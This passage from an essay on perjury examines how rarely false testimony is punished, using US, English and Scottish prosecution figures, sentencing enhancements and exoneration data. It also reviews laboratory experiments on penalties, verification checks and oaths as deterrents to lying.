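When this condition holds, innocent suspects always give precise accounts, and guilty ones only sometimes do. The judge convicts anyone who is vague and checks some of the precise accounts. The table shows an example with 60 innocent and 40 guilty suspects, in which convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a check is 5% as bad as a wrong verdict, and the extra penalty is half as bad as a conviction. The table gives the effort of lying as a percentage of what an acquittal is worth to the suspect.

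| | Starting point | Lying takes more effort | Checks are more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of lying | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Checks that give the right answer | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Guilty suspects who invent a precise account | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Precise accounts that the judge checks | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| Innocent suspects convicted | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Guilty suspects acquitted | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Making lying harder does not reduce the number of liars in this example. When lying takes more effort, the judge checks less, until guilty suspects are as willing to lie as before. Fewer innocent suspects suffer from mistaken checks, but more guilty ones go free. But more reliable checks reduce lying and both kinds of mistake.

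This is a problem for the view that courts need only make lying harder. In a trial, the opposing lawyer does most of the checking, and she may not reduce it as precisely as the model's judge does. But she also has a budget, and if she thought few witnesses would go to the trouble of lying, she would have less reason to pay an investigator.

The law may also forbid the judge to convict someone for being vague. In the 2020 version, the judge can still learn something from what suspects choose to say when they have a right to silence, but the extra penalty no longer helps. The reliability of the checks then matters even more.

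### Practised liars and forgetful honest witnesses

Sanchirico objects to judging witnesses by their behaviour partly because practised liars would learn to control it, so courts would mostly catch beginners. The same objection applies less strongly to his own test. An expert who has told the same story in 20 trials has heard most of the questions before. The employee could also describe a real dinner with his boss and change only the date. Nearly all of his details would then be true and easy to remember, and the lawyer would have to find something that ties the dinner to a different night.

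The difficulty of lying deters only people who recognise it, so overconfidence is a problem here too. Sanchirico thinks most people do recognise it, since even a poor chess player can know not to bet his house on a game.

Some honest people cannot provide many details. A suspect who spent the evening asleep at home has nobody to confirm it, but Ioannidis and colleagues' model assumes that every innocent suspect can give a precise account. An honest witness may have forgotten who paid for lunch. Sanchirico replies that hard questions are useful as long as they cause liars more trouble than honest witnesses. That is true, but if most witnesses are honest, many of those who stumble will be honest too.

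Sanchirico argues that liars do have more trouble, citing a review by DePaulo and colleagues of experiments in which liars gave fewer details and told less plausible stories than honest people. He thinks these experiments understate the difference because nobody cross-examined the liars. But nobody cross-examined the honest participants either, so the experiments cannot show how well honest accounts hold up against a hostile lawyer.

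## How often false testimony is punished

The arguments so far all depend on the assumption that courts rarely punish lying witnesses. The available figures support this, but they measure different things, and none includes the number of lies that went unpunished.

### Prosecutions and convictions

In 1956 and 1957, perjury accounted for 161 of 56,859 federal criminal cases in the United States, according to Cooter and Emons. In 1997, federal prosecutors brought 87 perjury cases out of nearly 50,000. Perjury's share of cases fell by more than a third, from 0.28% to about 0.17%, though Cooter and Emons write that it changed little. A search of computer records found 25 federal prosecutions in 1998 for lies told in civil suits.

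The newest counts come from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains federal prosecutors' records under the Freedom of Information Act. Between October 2025, when the fiscal year began, and May 2026, TRAC recorded two prosecutions and eight convictions under section 1621, the general perjury statute. Under section 1623, which covers federal courts and grand juries, it recorded two prosecutions and two convictions up to March. At that pace, a full year would bring about seven prosecutions and 16 convictions under the two statutes together. Convictions can outnumber prosecutions because some end cases begun in earlier years. For comparison, TRAC's *Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026) shows that prosecutors charged 1,134 people that month alone in cases referred by the FBI.

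TRAC's perjury figures don't count everyone charged with perjury. TRAC's *FY to Date Bulletins by Topic, July 2025* (2025) lists section 1621 among its "lead charge" bulletins. TRAC's *About the Data* defines the lead charge as the one the prosecutor considers most important, which the prosecutor first records when the case arrives. A cartel boss charged with both running the cartel and lying about it under oath would probably appear only under the cartel offence. TRAC's *About the Law* describes such choices as often "somewhat subjective". Section 1621 also covers any federal oath, so some people in the count may have lied on a sworn form rather than in court. The 1997 figure may rest on a different definition, so the apparent fall from 87 prosecutions a year to about seven could be partly or wholly due to a difference in what was counted.

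These figures also leave out the state courts, which hold most American trials.

English figures look much higher. Hansard (1997), the official record of the British Parliament, gives 149 people prosecuted for perjury in England and Wales in 1979 and 232 in 1995. Hansard (1999) gives 238 for 1997, nearly three times the American federal figure for that year, although England and Wales have about a fifth of the population. But the English totals include lies told outside court. One of the laws on Hansard's list makes it a crime to give false information to obtain a passport, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Public Justice Offences*. Soothill, Francis and Ackerley (2004), in *Perjury and false statements*, counted 5,290 people convicted at least once between 1979 and 2001, or about 230 a year, while Hansard's figures for 1979 to 1995 average 161 convictions a year. They also found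 that convictions declined, but Hansard's total was higher in 1995 than in 1979. The study may have counted more convictions because it used a different list of offences, and it may have found a decline because it included the years after 1995.

The Scottish Government's *Statistics for perjury charges* covers people whose main charge was perjury or getting someone else to commit it. Over five years, prosecutors brought eight such people to court. Courts convicted six and sent two of them to prison.

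| Where and when | Number | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. federal courts, 1956 and 1957 | 161 | Perjury prosecutions, out of 56,859 criminal cases |
| U.S. federal courts, 1997 | 87 | Perjury prosecutions, out of nearly 50,000 criminal cases |
| U.S. federal courts, 1998 | 25 | Prosecutions for perjury in civil cases |
| Section 1621, October 2025 to May 2026 | 2 | Defendants with perjury as the lead charge |
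| Section 1623, October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 | Defendants with a false declaration as the lead charge |
| England and Wales, 1995 | 232 | People prosecuted for perjury and related offences, some of them outside court |
| Scotland, 2015–16 to 2019–20 | 8 | People prosecuted with perjury, or getting someone else to commit it, as the main charge |

The share of disbelieved witnesses who later face charges would be a more useful figure. In 1998, a member of the House of Lords asked how often prosecutors had charged convicted defendants, or alibi witnesses whom the jury had disbelieved, over their testimony. The minister replied that none of the United Kingdom's three court databases identified cases in that much detail (Hansard, 1998).

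### Why prosecutors bring so few cases

Suppose the plaintiff wins the cartel suit and a prosecutor considers charging the employee with perjury. The prosecutor has to prove what the employee believed, so the employee can always say that he forgot. The criminologist Franklin Zimring, quoted by Cooter and Emons, observes that judges and juries discount such convenient memory lapses, but that few witnesses who claim them will face perjury charges.

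The *Bronston* rule protects other evasive witnesses if their answers are literally true. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had a Swiss bank account, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that his company once had, which was true, but he didn't mention that he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts have been reluctant to extend this protection. A vague question rules out a conviction only if it is fundamentally ambiguous, so the employee could not escape a charge just by arguing that "meeting" can mean several things.

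The two-witness rule also makes perjury harder to prosecute under section 1621, but not under section 1623, which Congress added in 1970. *Perjury*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide, says the newer statute removed some of the proof problems in "these difficult prosecutions".

Perjury cases made up a smaller share of federal cases in 1997 than in the 1950s. If the two-witness rule had been the main obstacle to prosecution, one would expect them to have become more common after 1970. The decline is weak evidence that easier rules of proof do not by themselves lead to many more prosecutions, because the mix of federal crime also changed over those decades.

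Perjury also goes unpunished unless prosecutors choose to bring charges. Cooter and Emons looked at which kinds of perjury attract them. Prosecutors sometimes charge perjury when they cannot prove the underlying crime. Alger Hiss, a former State Department official accused of spying for the Soviet Union, was convicted of perjury but never of espionage. Officials who lie repeatedly or emphatically in court also risk prosecution, as do witnesses in civil suits if there is clear proof that they lied for gain. Prosecutors have charged a surgeon who kept inflating his credentials as an expert witness, a lawyer who lied about a conflict of interest, and a clergyman who lied while suing a newspaper over a story about his affair.

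Ordinary witnesses whom a court disbelieves are rarely charged with perjury. When a defendant pleads not guilty, testifies and loses, a perjury charge almost never follows, because the prosecutor has already won and a second trial would take time she could spend on another crime. When a police officer lies for the prosecution, charging him may also deprive her office of a regular witness and cast doubt on its earlier convictions. Prosecutors may hold back partly to avoid frightening honest witnesses, but a busy prosecutor without that concern would probably do much the same.

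### Lawsuits against witnesses

Witnesses in American and English courts cannot be sued for their testimony, even for deliberate lies that would be libel if printed in a newspaper. Lawyers take this immunity so much for granted that, according to Cooter and Emons, leading scholars of the subject struggle to cite an authority for it. The usual justification is that without it, people who lost their cases would sue honest witnesses too.

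Victims of false testimony can seek compensation in some cases. If the false witness is also the criminal, American restitution laws may let the court order compensation for all the consequences of the crime, which can include the lie. A South Australian statute lets people sue over perjury in civil proceedings. The German Civil Code allows damages against someone who intentionally harms another person in a way that violates "good morals". German judges have applied this to false testimony, but very narrowly, and the country's constitutional court has ruled that parties are not liable for statements they believe. A committee of British jurists was so alarmed by the frequency of perjury that it recommended letting victims recover damages in Britain too.

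Cooter and Emons find that suits against witnesses for false testimony are rare even where the law allows them. A plaintiff would face many of the same difficulties as a prosecutor in proving what the witness believed, and would have to pay for the suit.

### Longer sentences for defendants who lie

A criminal defendant can be punished for lying on the witness stand without a separate perjury prosecution. If a federal jury convicts him and the judge finds that he lied, the sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence for the original crime.

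In *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court approved raising a defendant's offence level for perjury at trial. Sharon Dunnigan was on trial for conspiring to distribute cocaine, and five witnesses described her part in the trade. She was the only defence witness, and she denied everything, including selling crack cocaine to a man named Edward Dickerson. The prosecution then called Dickerson, who testified that he had bought some from her in a sale that the authorities were monitoring. The jury convicted her, and the judge raised her offence level by two for perjury.

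An appeals court reversed the sentence increase. It expected judges to impose one on every defendant who testified and was convicted, and thought this might deter defendants from testifying. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the right to testify does not include a right to commit perjury, and that if the defendant objects to the increase, the judge must find that the testimony meets every element of perjury. The increase should not apply to a defendant who was honestly confused, or to one who truthfully described acting under duress but failed to persuade the jury that this excused the crime. The Court accepted that judges will sometimes make mistakes, but considered this risk unavoidable in a system that relies on sworn testimony.

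Federal offence levels run from 1 to 43, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*. Dunnigan's level started at 22. The table shows how two more levels change the recommended sentence for someone with little or no criminal record.

| Offence level | Recommended sentence | Two levels higher | Increase in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10–16 months | 15–21 months | 5 months |
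| 22 | 41–51 months | 51–63 months | 10 months |
| 32 | 121–151 months | 151–188 months | 30 months |

The penalty therefore grows with the seriousness of the crime, which makes sense as a deterrent, since a defendant who faces more time in prison gains more from a successful lie. But the penalty may be too small to deter lying. Suppose a defendant at level 22 has an 80% chance of conviction if he does not testify. If judges always impose the increase and sentence at the bottom of the range, lying shortens his expected time in prison as long as it reduces his chance of conviction below 64%. If judges impose the increase only half the time, lying does so as long as it reduces that chance below 71%.

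A separate perjury conviction can bring a longer sentence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, another archived guide, a judge can base the sentence for perjury about a crime on how serious that crime was, starting six levels below the crime's own offence level, up to a limit of level 30. A lie about a level 32 drug crime would start at level 26, for which the guidelines recommend at least 63 months, more than the five-year maximum for a single count. This partly answers Cooter and Emons's complaint that perjury law takes no account of how much a witness gains by lying.

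Judges use the two-level increase far more often than prosecutors bring perjury charges, but the published totals don't show how much more often. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments* shows that 1,355 of 61,239 people, or 2.2%, received an increase for obstructing justice in fiscal year 2025. That category covers perjury and other kinds of obstruction, and 60 of the 1,355 had used encryption or similar technology. If only one in 20 of the increases was for lying at trial, that would still be about 68 people, about four times the 16 perjury convictions a year that TRAC's recent figures suggest.

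A defendant whose lie wins him an acquittal avoids the increase, because the court has no sentence to lengthen. The increase also does not apply in civil suits or to witnesses who are not being sentenced, such as the employee or a lying police officer. It can lengthen an honest defendant's sentence, though, because the evidence that led a jury to wrongly convict him may also lead the judge to treat his truthful denial as perjury.

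### How common lying is

Cooter and Emons call slanted testimony "endemic". They cite a 1954 study by two lie-detector examiners, Arthur and Reid. For years, judges of the Chicago Municipal Court had used lie-detector tests to help decide disputes, and Reid's laboratory handled 312 paternity disputes over six years. The examiners concluded that 93% of the people they tested had lied in court about their sexual relationship. Some men had denied any intercourse during the period of conception, and some women had only exaggerated how often it took place.

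The examiners had no independent record of what had happened, and they were judging the results of a test that their own laboratory sold. A lie detector can also mistake honest people for liars. If the test caught every liar but flagged half of the honest people, 86% of those tested must have lied to produce the 93% figure. If it flagged 80% of the honest people, 65% must have lied. Even with an extremely poor test, then, the figure would imply a good deal of lying. In cases where one party swore that the two had had sex and the other swore that they had not, at least one of them was wrong.

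The larger problem is that these witnesses were unusual. Both parties had a direct interest in the outcome and had failed to settle their dispute, often nobody else had seen what happened, and no reliable test could prove fatherhood. Their cases are therefore a poor guide to the testimony of a pedestrian who saw a car crash. Not every lie in the study would count as perjury either, because the exact number of times a couple had sex might not be material.

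Research has not established a reliable rate of police perjury. Cooter and Emons describe a scandal in New York City, where officers called their own perjury "testilying". If a trial fell on an arresting officer's day off, a colleague on duty would falsely testify that he had seen what the absent officer saw, though the events themselves might be real. In other cases, officers lied to cover up their own crimes.

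The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 147 people exonerated in the United States in 2024. Perjury or another false accusation played a part in 106 of the cases (72%). Officials committed perjury in 39 cases, and in 11, someone knowingly presented perjured testimony. The registry has since found more exonerations from that year, raising the total to 158.

The registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025 by early April 2026, according to excerpts from its 2025 report in *April 14* (The Charles Smith Blog, 2026). This was the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, though the registry expects to find more. *April 29; National Registry* (Levy, 2026) includes a further excerpt, which lists 30 cases of perjury by an official and 10 in which officials knowingly permitted perjured testimony. The share of cases with official perjury rose from 27% to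 31%, but this does not show that officials lied more often, because there are few cases and the 2025 count is incomplete.

The registry counts only wrongful convictions that somebody later discovered, so the 72% does not measure the share of trials in which someone lies. Suppose a state's juries convict 10,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and witnesses lied in 144 of those 200 cases. The share among wrongful convictions is 72% whether witnesses lied in 98 of the 9,800 correct convictions or in 4,900 of them. The registry also excludes lies that led to acquittals or affected only civil suits.

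Its category is also broader than courtroom perjury. It includes the case of Patience Frazier, a Nevada woman who pleaded guilty to manslaughter after the authorities accused her of using drugs to induce an abortion. Because she pleaded guilty, no witness had to testify against her at a trial. One person's dishonesty can also produce many cases. More than 200 people in Chicago were wrongly convicted of possessing drugs and weapons that a police sergeant, Ronald Watts, and his officers had planted.

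The registry's cases do show that a lie can go undiscovered for so long that it may be too late to punish. In 1998, a jury in Minneapolis convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary after a man from the neighbourhood identified him as the person running from the house. Townsend later met the man in prison, where the man admitted that he had committed the burglary himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Townsend left prison in 2007 and received a full pardon in 2025. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring perjury charges, and state time limits vary. The people cleared in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison.

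### From counts to a probability

Calculating the sanction probability, *r*, requires knowing how many false statements witnesses make and how many of those courts punish. The prosecution figures give only a rough idea of how many are punished, because they miss some convictions for lying in court and include some for lying elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many false statements witnesses make. The Chicago study covers an unusual kind of case, the stories of testilying don't provide a total, and the exonerations are drawn from wrongful convictions rather than from testimony.

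The punishment rate, *r*, also depends on whether we count lies or the people who tell them. If an officer tells 100 lies over a career and a court convicts him for one of them, *r* is 1% per lie. An officer who foresaw this would expect to be punished eventually, and might worry more than he would about a single 1% risk.

Because perjury convictions are so few, however, one can estimate how rare lying would have to be for *r* to be high. The table combines hypothetical numbers of lies with two annual totals of convictions in the federal courts. The first total, 16, is the recent pace in TRAC's figures. The second, 87, counts every prosecution in 1997 as a conviction. Both totals treat each conviction as punishment for one lie in court.

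| Material lies in federal courts each year | *r* with 16 convictions | *r* with 87 convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| 2,370 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.87% |
| 50,000 | 0.03% | 0.17% |

The second row uses the Sentencing Commission's figures. In fiscal year 2025, 2,370 people received no sentence reduction for accepting responsibility. Defendants who plead guilty usually receive one, so this figure roughly approximates the number convicted after a trial. If exactly one witness lied in each of those cases, and nobody lied in any trial that ended in acquittal, pre-trial hearing or civil suit, *r* would be between 0.7% and 3.7%. Lies in those other proceedings would lower it.

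In the earlier example, fear of formal punishment alone would make the employee tell the truth if *r* reached 20%. At that rate, 16 convictions a year would mean that witnesses told only 80 material lies a year in the entire federal court system, and 87 convictions would mean 435. Both totals are hard to believe, but the figures are not enough to determine whether his real risk is closer to one in 100 or one in several thousand.

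Defendants who lie at their own trials may be punished more often than other witnesses. Suppose 1,000 federal defendants lie on the stand each year, and a tenth of the 1,355 sentence increases for obstruction are for those lies. Courts would then punish about 14% of those defendants, many times the rate for other witnesses under most of the assumptions in the table. But a defendant like Dunnigan risks about ten more months in prison, while the employee risks a criminal conviction he would not otherwise have.

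## Whether uncertain penalties change what witnesses say

If courts punish somewhere between one lie in 100 and one in several thousand, the employee in the cartel case has almost no reason to fear a perjury charge, according to the deterrence inequality. But he may not weigh the odds as the inequality assumes. Trial records can't show whether he does, because no court assigns perjury penalties at random and then finds out who lied. Researchers can do both in a laboratory.

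### When to believe a stranger

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when it makes sense to believe someone whose motives are unknown. In their theory, a speaker knows which of two options is better for a listener and recommends one. If the listener thinks he probably wants her to choose badly, she should ignore him. But if the penalty for lying is larger than anything he could gain from a lie, he will tell the truth, and a listener who knows about the penalty can believe him. Verification, meaning a chance that someone checks what he says, can also give her reason to believe him.

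Verification can help the listener even if it does not make the speaker more honest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the speaker wants to help the listener, and someone corrects half of all lies before she hears them. Even if every hostile speaker lies, the advice she hears is right 60% of the time. An experiment therefore has to measure how often speakers tell the truth separately from how often listeners choose correctly.

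### Two experts with opposite interests

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested these ideas on 324 university students. The students had a minute to answer each two-choice maths problem from an American college entrance test. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank at no cost. A control group worked alone.

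In the other groups, the experimenter picked two students as experts before each problem, showed them the correct answer, and let each tell the rest which answer to choose. Both could lie. One expert gained 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other's gains and losses were reversed. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50. The listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which one gained from correct answers.

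Boudreau and McCubbins then added three kinds of deterrent:

- a penalty of $15, $5 or $1 for every false statement
- a check of both statements, either always or half of the time, after which the experimenter silently replaced any false statement with the right answer
- the same checks with a charge of $1 or $2 for an expert caught lying

Everyone knew which rules were in force. The table compares the results with what the hostile expert stood to gain. Each listener who went from right to wrong was worth $1 to him, because he gained 50 cents instead of losing 50. The second column assumes that a lie would mislead four listeners if it reached them.

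| Deterrent | Hostile expert's average gain from lying | Change in experts' truth-telling | Change in listeners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | (baseline) | +14† |
| $1 penalty | $3.00 | +41 | +51 |
| $5 penalty | −$1.00 | +45 | +50 |
| $15 penalty | −$11.00 | +44 | +56 |
| 50% check | $2.00 | +5† | +23 |
| 50% check, $1 charge | $1.50 | +41 | +46 |
| 50% check, $2 charge | $1.00 | +35 | +40 |
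| 100% check | $0 | +22† | +54 |
| 100% check, $1 charge | −$1.00 | +46 | +58 |
| 100% check, $2 charge | −$2.00 | all told the truth | +60 |

*Changes are in percentage points. The baseline for truth-telling is experts who faced no deterrent, and the baseline for accuracy is students who worked alone. † marks estimates that could be due to chance.*

### What made the experts more honest

The $1 penalty raised truth-telling about as much as the $15 penalty. That is surprising because only the $15 penalty makes every lie unprofitable. Even a lie that misled all 11 listeners would gain the hostile expert only $11. The $1 penalty should deter him only if he expects to mislead fewer than one listener, as he might on a very easy problem. But the estimates are imprecise, and the effect of the $1 penalty could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 67 percentage points, so the two penalties may not be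 equally effective.

When there was no charge for getting caught lying, checking half of the statements had no clear effect on honesty. This fits the inequality, since a lie that might succeed is still worth telling if getting caught costs nothing. With a $1 charge, the same check raised truth-telling by 41 points, although the charge costs a liar only 50 cents on average. A $2 charge worked no better.

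One comparison goes against the inequality if a typical lie was worth more than $2. If a lie would gain the expert *g* dollars, the $1 penalty leaves him *g* − 1 and the 50% check leaves him *g*/2, so the check should deter him more whenever *g* is above 2. In the experiment, the penalty deterred lying much more than the check did. The experts apparently responded more to being charged for lying than to how the charge affected their average earnings.

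Some of the participants' behaviour fits no theory. A few experts lied even though they knew the experimenter would correct them, and some listeners chose the wrong answer after hearing the right one from a source that could not be wrong. Afterwards, students who had acted oddly said they had been bored, made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen. Lupia and McCubbins once paid people to predict that a coin had landed on heads, whether or not it had, and only 86% did so.

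### What helped the listeners

Listeners became more accurate under every deterrent, including those that hardly changed the experts' behaviour. The 50% check alone raised accuracy by 23 points, presumably in large part because it corrected about half the lies.

In another version of the experiment, the experts could argue in writing. Each had three turns to give reasons for an answer, and in some sessions each turn cost $1. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, yet listeners were about 44 points more accurate than students who worked alone. People can evidently learn from an argument even when one side always lies.

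It is less clear whether hearing two opposed experts helps when they give no reasons and face no deterrent. Boudreau and McCubbins say in their conclusion that competition by itself leads to enough truth-telling to improve decisions, but in their results section they say that it tends not to help. Only one of their four statistical tests showed a clear benefit, with listeners giving more correct answers than the control group. That test counts a blank as a mistake, so listeners who guess more often also tend to score higher. A second test found a gain in earnings of about six cents per problem, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The other two tests excluded the occasions when both experts told the truth, so they could not have detected a benefit that came from those occasions.

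Boudreau's (2007) dissertation, *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, reports a smaller set of results from the same kind of experiment. Without a deterrent, the friendly expert told the truth 10 times out of 12 and the hostile one 3 times out of 12. Listeners earned 19 cents per problem, compared with 13 cents for students who worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Both works suggest that competition alone helps a little at most. They cannot show that competition makes experts more honest, because they do not compare experts who faced an opponent with similar experts who did not.

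The benefit came mainly when the two experts agreed. With no deterrent in force, listeners who heard two true statements were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than listeners who heard at least one false one. Both experts lied on the same problem only twice, so trusting them when they agreed was a good rule, although in theory listeners should have ignored matching statements because both experts might be lying.

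### Weaker listeners and harder problems

Jurors often hear expert testimony on subjects they know little about. Boudreau (2007), in *Jurors are competent cue-takers*, argues that penalties and checks can make up for this. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, examined the claim by splitting listeners at the median maths score and separating problems that most of the control group solved from those that most got wrong.

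| | Weaker students | Stronger students | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 2 | 29 |
| Two experts, no deterrent | 7 | 19 | 13 | 25 |
| $1 penalty | 28 | 32 | 36 | 44 |
| $15 penalty | 35 | 36 | 40 | 53 |
| 50% check | 32 | 29 | −9 | 50 |
| 50% check, $1 charge | 20 | 16 | 43 | 35 |
| 50% check, $2 charge | 29 | 39 | 14 | 45 |
| Reasons, free of charge | 27 | 34 | 12 | 45 |

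*Estimated earnings in cents per problem. One estimate exceeds the 50 cents a listener could earn because it comes from a statistical model.*

Without a deterrent, stronger students earned more than twice as much as weaker ones. Under every penalty and check, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, which may be because students who can trust the experts do not need to solve the problem themselves.

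Hearing the experts' reasons also narrowed the gap between students, but it did not help with hard problems. On those, listeners who read the experts' arguments earned 12 cents, while those who heard only statements earned 13. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments were too hard to follow or turned into accusations of lying. The large benefit of hearing reasons therefore came from problems that most people could have solved alone.

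The individual figures are not very reliable. As the charge attached to a 50% check rises from nothing to $1 and then $2, listeners' earnings on hard problems rise from −9 cents to 43 cents, then fall to 14 cents. There is no obvious reason why doubling the charge would make listeners so much worse off.

### A single speaker

The small penalties were much less effective without a second expert. In other experiments for the dissertation, Boudreau gave listeners only one speaker, and the listeners knew that this speaker earned money when they answered wrongly. Students who worked alone earned 13 cents per problem. Listeners earned 39 cents if the speaker faced a $15 penalty, but only 17 cents with a $1 penalty and 10 cents with a $5 penalty.

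An opponent probably makes small penalties more effective. If the other expert tells the truth, a liar can only create a disagreement, and he may not think that is worth a one-dollar penalty. Listeners can also take agreement between the experts as a sign of honesty, which they can't do when the only speaker wants them to be wrong. In a trial, the employee would rather lie if nobody else who was at the cartel meeting will testify.

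The listeners were also too suspicious, which lost part of the value of checking. When the experimenter checked 90% of statements, a listener who copied every answer would have earned at least 40 cents per problem on average, but listeners earned 25. When the experimenter checked 70%, copying every answer would have earned at least 20 cents, but they earned 16.

Two weak deterrents worked better together than either did alone. Listeners earned 8 cents when the speaker faced a 30% chance of being checked and a $2 charge if caught, 17 cents when he faced only the $1 penalty, and 26 cents when he faced both the check and the penalty. The inequality helps explain this, because a check reduces the gain from lying and so leaves the penalty less to outweigh. The check alone should deter lies worth up to 86 cents and the penalty alone lies worth up to $1, but together they should deter lies worth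 up to $2.29. Adding a weak deterrent to a strong one made no clear difference.

### How far this resembles a courtroom

Boudreau and McCubbins compare the penalties in their experiment to perjury law and the checks to cross-examination. The second comparison is weak because the experimenter replaced a lie with the truth without telling the listeners who had lied. A cross-examiner tries to discredit a witness in front of the jury, which may then doubt everything else he has said. But she may show only that his story is false, not what really happened.

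The checks were also always accurate, so an honest expert never paid a penalty or had a true statement changed. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the threat of punishment would frighten honest witnesses or make them pretend to be unsure. Because every statement was "a" or "b", an expert could not be vague or claim to have forgotten, though he could stay silent in the sessions with reasons.

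The students knew the rules better than most witnesses do. The experimenter explained them, paid students 25 cents for each correct answer on a quiz about them, and went over any mistakes. Boudreau and McCubbins acknowledge that their conclusions depend on this knowledge. A witness may have only a vague idea of how often courts punish perjury.

A more serious problem with the comparison to perjury law is that a perjury conviction is severe but very unlikely, and the experiments included no penalty like it. The $1 penalty was small and applied to every false statement. The lowest chance of a charge was 50% with two experts and 30% with one. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that a harsh sentence can make up for rare prosecution.

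Boudreau and McCubbins also conclude that reformers need not replace the adversarial system with questioning by judges. But they did not test a neutral questioner, so their results do not show which system is better.

### Oaths without punishment

The $1 penalty may have worked partly because the experimenter called it a penalty for lying. This told the experts that a false statement was a lie, when they might otherwise have seen it as an ordinary move in a game. Experiments on oaths suggest that such labels matter.

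*Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which one player saw the roll of a die and told another player the number. The second player then guessed the number, and the guess decided what both earned. In one version, a successful lie gained the first player 1 and cost the other 5. In others, it helped both players, helped only the listener or harmed both. Before the game, some of the first players were asked to sign an oath swearing to "tell the truth and always provide honest answers". They were free to refuse, but 222 of the 230 signed. Nobody punished them for breaking the oath.

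When the instructions called a false message a lie, the oath reduced lying by half. When the instructions were neutral, the effect was weaker and was clear only among people who made one decision instead of four. Even then, people under oath took longer to decide to lie. In the deterrence inequality, an oath without a penalty changes nothing, because it affects neither the chance of exposure nor the size of any loss. These players must therefore have disliked breaking their word.

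Courts already do much of what worked here. A witness swears to tell the truth, and everyone in the courtroom would call a false answer a lie. But Jacquemet and colleagues base their oath on research suggesting that promises bind people more strongly when made freely. The employee must swear or affirm before he can testify, and he may think of it as a formality.

Oaths may also have the least effect on the people courts worry about most. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020) found that in a tax experiment, an oath reduced the number of people who lied about part of their income, but not the number of chronic liars. If witnesses behave the same way, an oath might stop someone from exaggerating how clearly he saw his boss, but have little effect on someone who has decided to deny everything.

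Not all studies find that asking people to promise to tell the truth makes them more honest. Tobias Cagala and colleagues reported no effect in their 2024 paper, *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*. The benefit of a promise may depend on its wording, how people make it and what they stand to gain by breaking it.

### Whether audiences believe sworn statements

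If an oath and the threat of punishment make people more honest, listeners have reason to trust sworn statements more than unsworn ones. In 2004, Lupia reported on a national survey that asked people whether the government would go on managing air traffic control. They were more likely to accept a safety expert's answer if they heard that the expert had "testified under oath".

Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, re-examined that survey of 1,067 Americans and largely confirmed the result. But the oath had no clear overall effect on answers to the survey's similar questions about airbags and Medicare premiums. In a further experiment, a telephone survey of 514 people, hearing a supporting claim from testimony before Congress rather than a press release made no clear overall difference to opinions on any of four policies. The source made some difference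 when people also heard an opposing claim, but mainly on one issue, limits on medical malpractice suits.

Two smaller studies were meant to make the oath more noticeable. In the first, 283 students read experts' claims about three policies, either as statements to the press or as testimony under oath. The oath did not clearly change whether they believed a claim, supported the policy or expected it to become law. In the second, 102 people read the text with a photograph of either a man raising his hand to take an oath or a man at a press conference. Which photograph they saw made no clear difference either.

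Nyhan suggests that people may discount testimony because prosecutors rarely charge perjury, particularly over opinions about policy. That would be sensible, because an expert who swears that private companies would run air traffic control more cheaply is unlikely to be prosecuted, even if he doubts it himself. The employee's statement about where his boss was is a better candidate for a perjury charge, and a jury would also see how he responded to questioning. The respondents saw no questioning, so these studies test the reputation of sworn testimony more than the procedures behind it.

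### What this means for the employee

The experiments suggest that the deterrence inequality should also include what a person would give up to avoid lying, like the $30,000 the employee would pay for a clear conscience in the earlier example. An oath seems to raise that amount, and so might a small penalty that marks a false statement as a lie. That would explain why a $1 penalty deterred experts who could have earned several times as much by lying.

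But the amount people will give up to stay honest may not grow with the stakes. Using the earlier figures and a 40% chance of exposure, the employee would gain $39,500 on average by lying. A student's willingness to give up $3 to stay honest doesn't show that the employee would give up $39,500.

The experiments are more informative about consequences that a liar is likely to face, such as losing credibility on the stand or being rebuked by the judge. They suggest that a court could encourage honesty more by making a modest consequence likely than by making a rare punishment harsher. A direct test would have to compare a common, mild penalty with a rare, severe one that takes the same amount from liars on average, and none of these experiments did so.

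## Whether cross-examination separates liars from honest witnesses

In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, every check was accurate. A cross-examiner, by contrast, has to make liars stumble more often than honest witnesses do, and it is seldom possible to tell from a trial whether she did.

Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), in *Disorder in the courtroom*, describe transcripts of trials in which children aged 5 to 13 testified that someone had sexually abused them. Under cross-examination, 75% of the children changed at least one part of their testimony, and some withdrew the allegation. The transcripts are consistent both with cross-examination exposing false accusations and with it wearing down truthful children.

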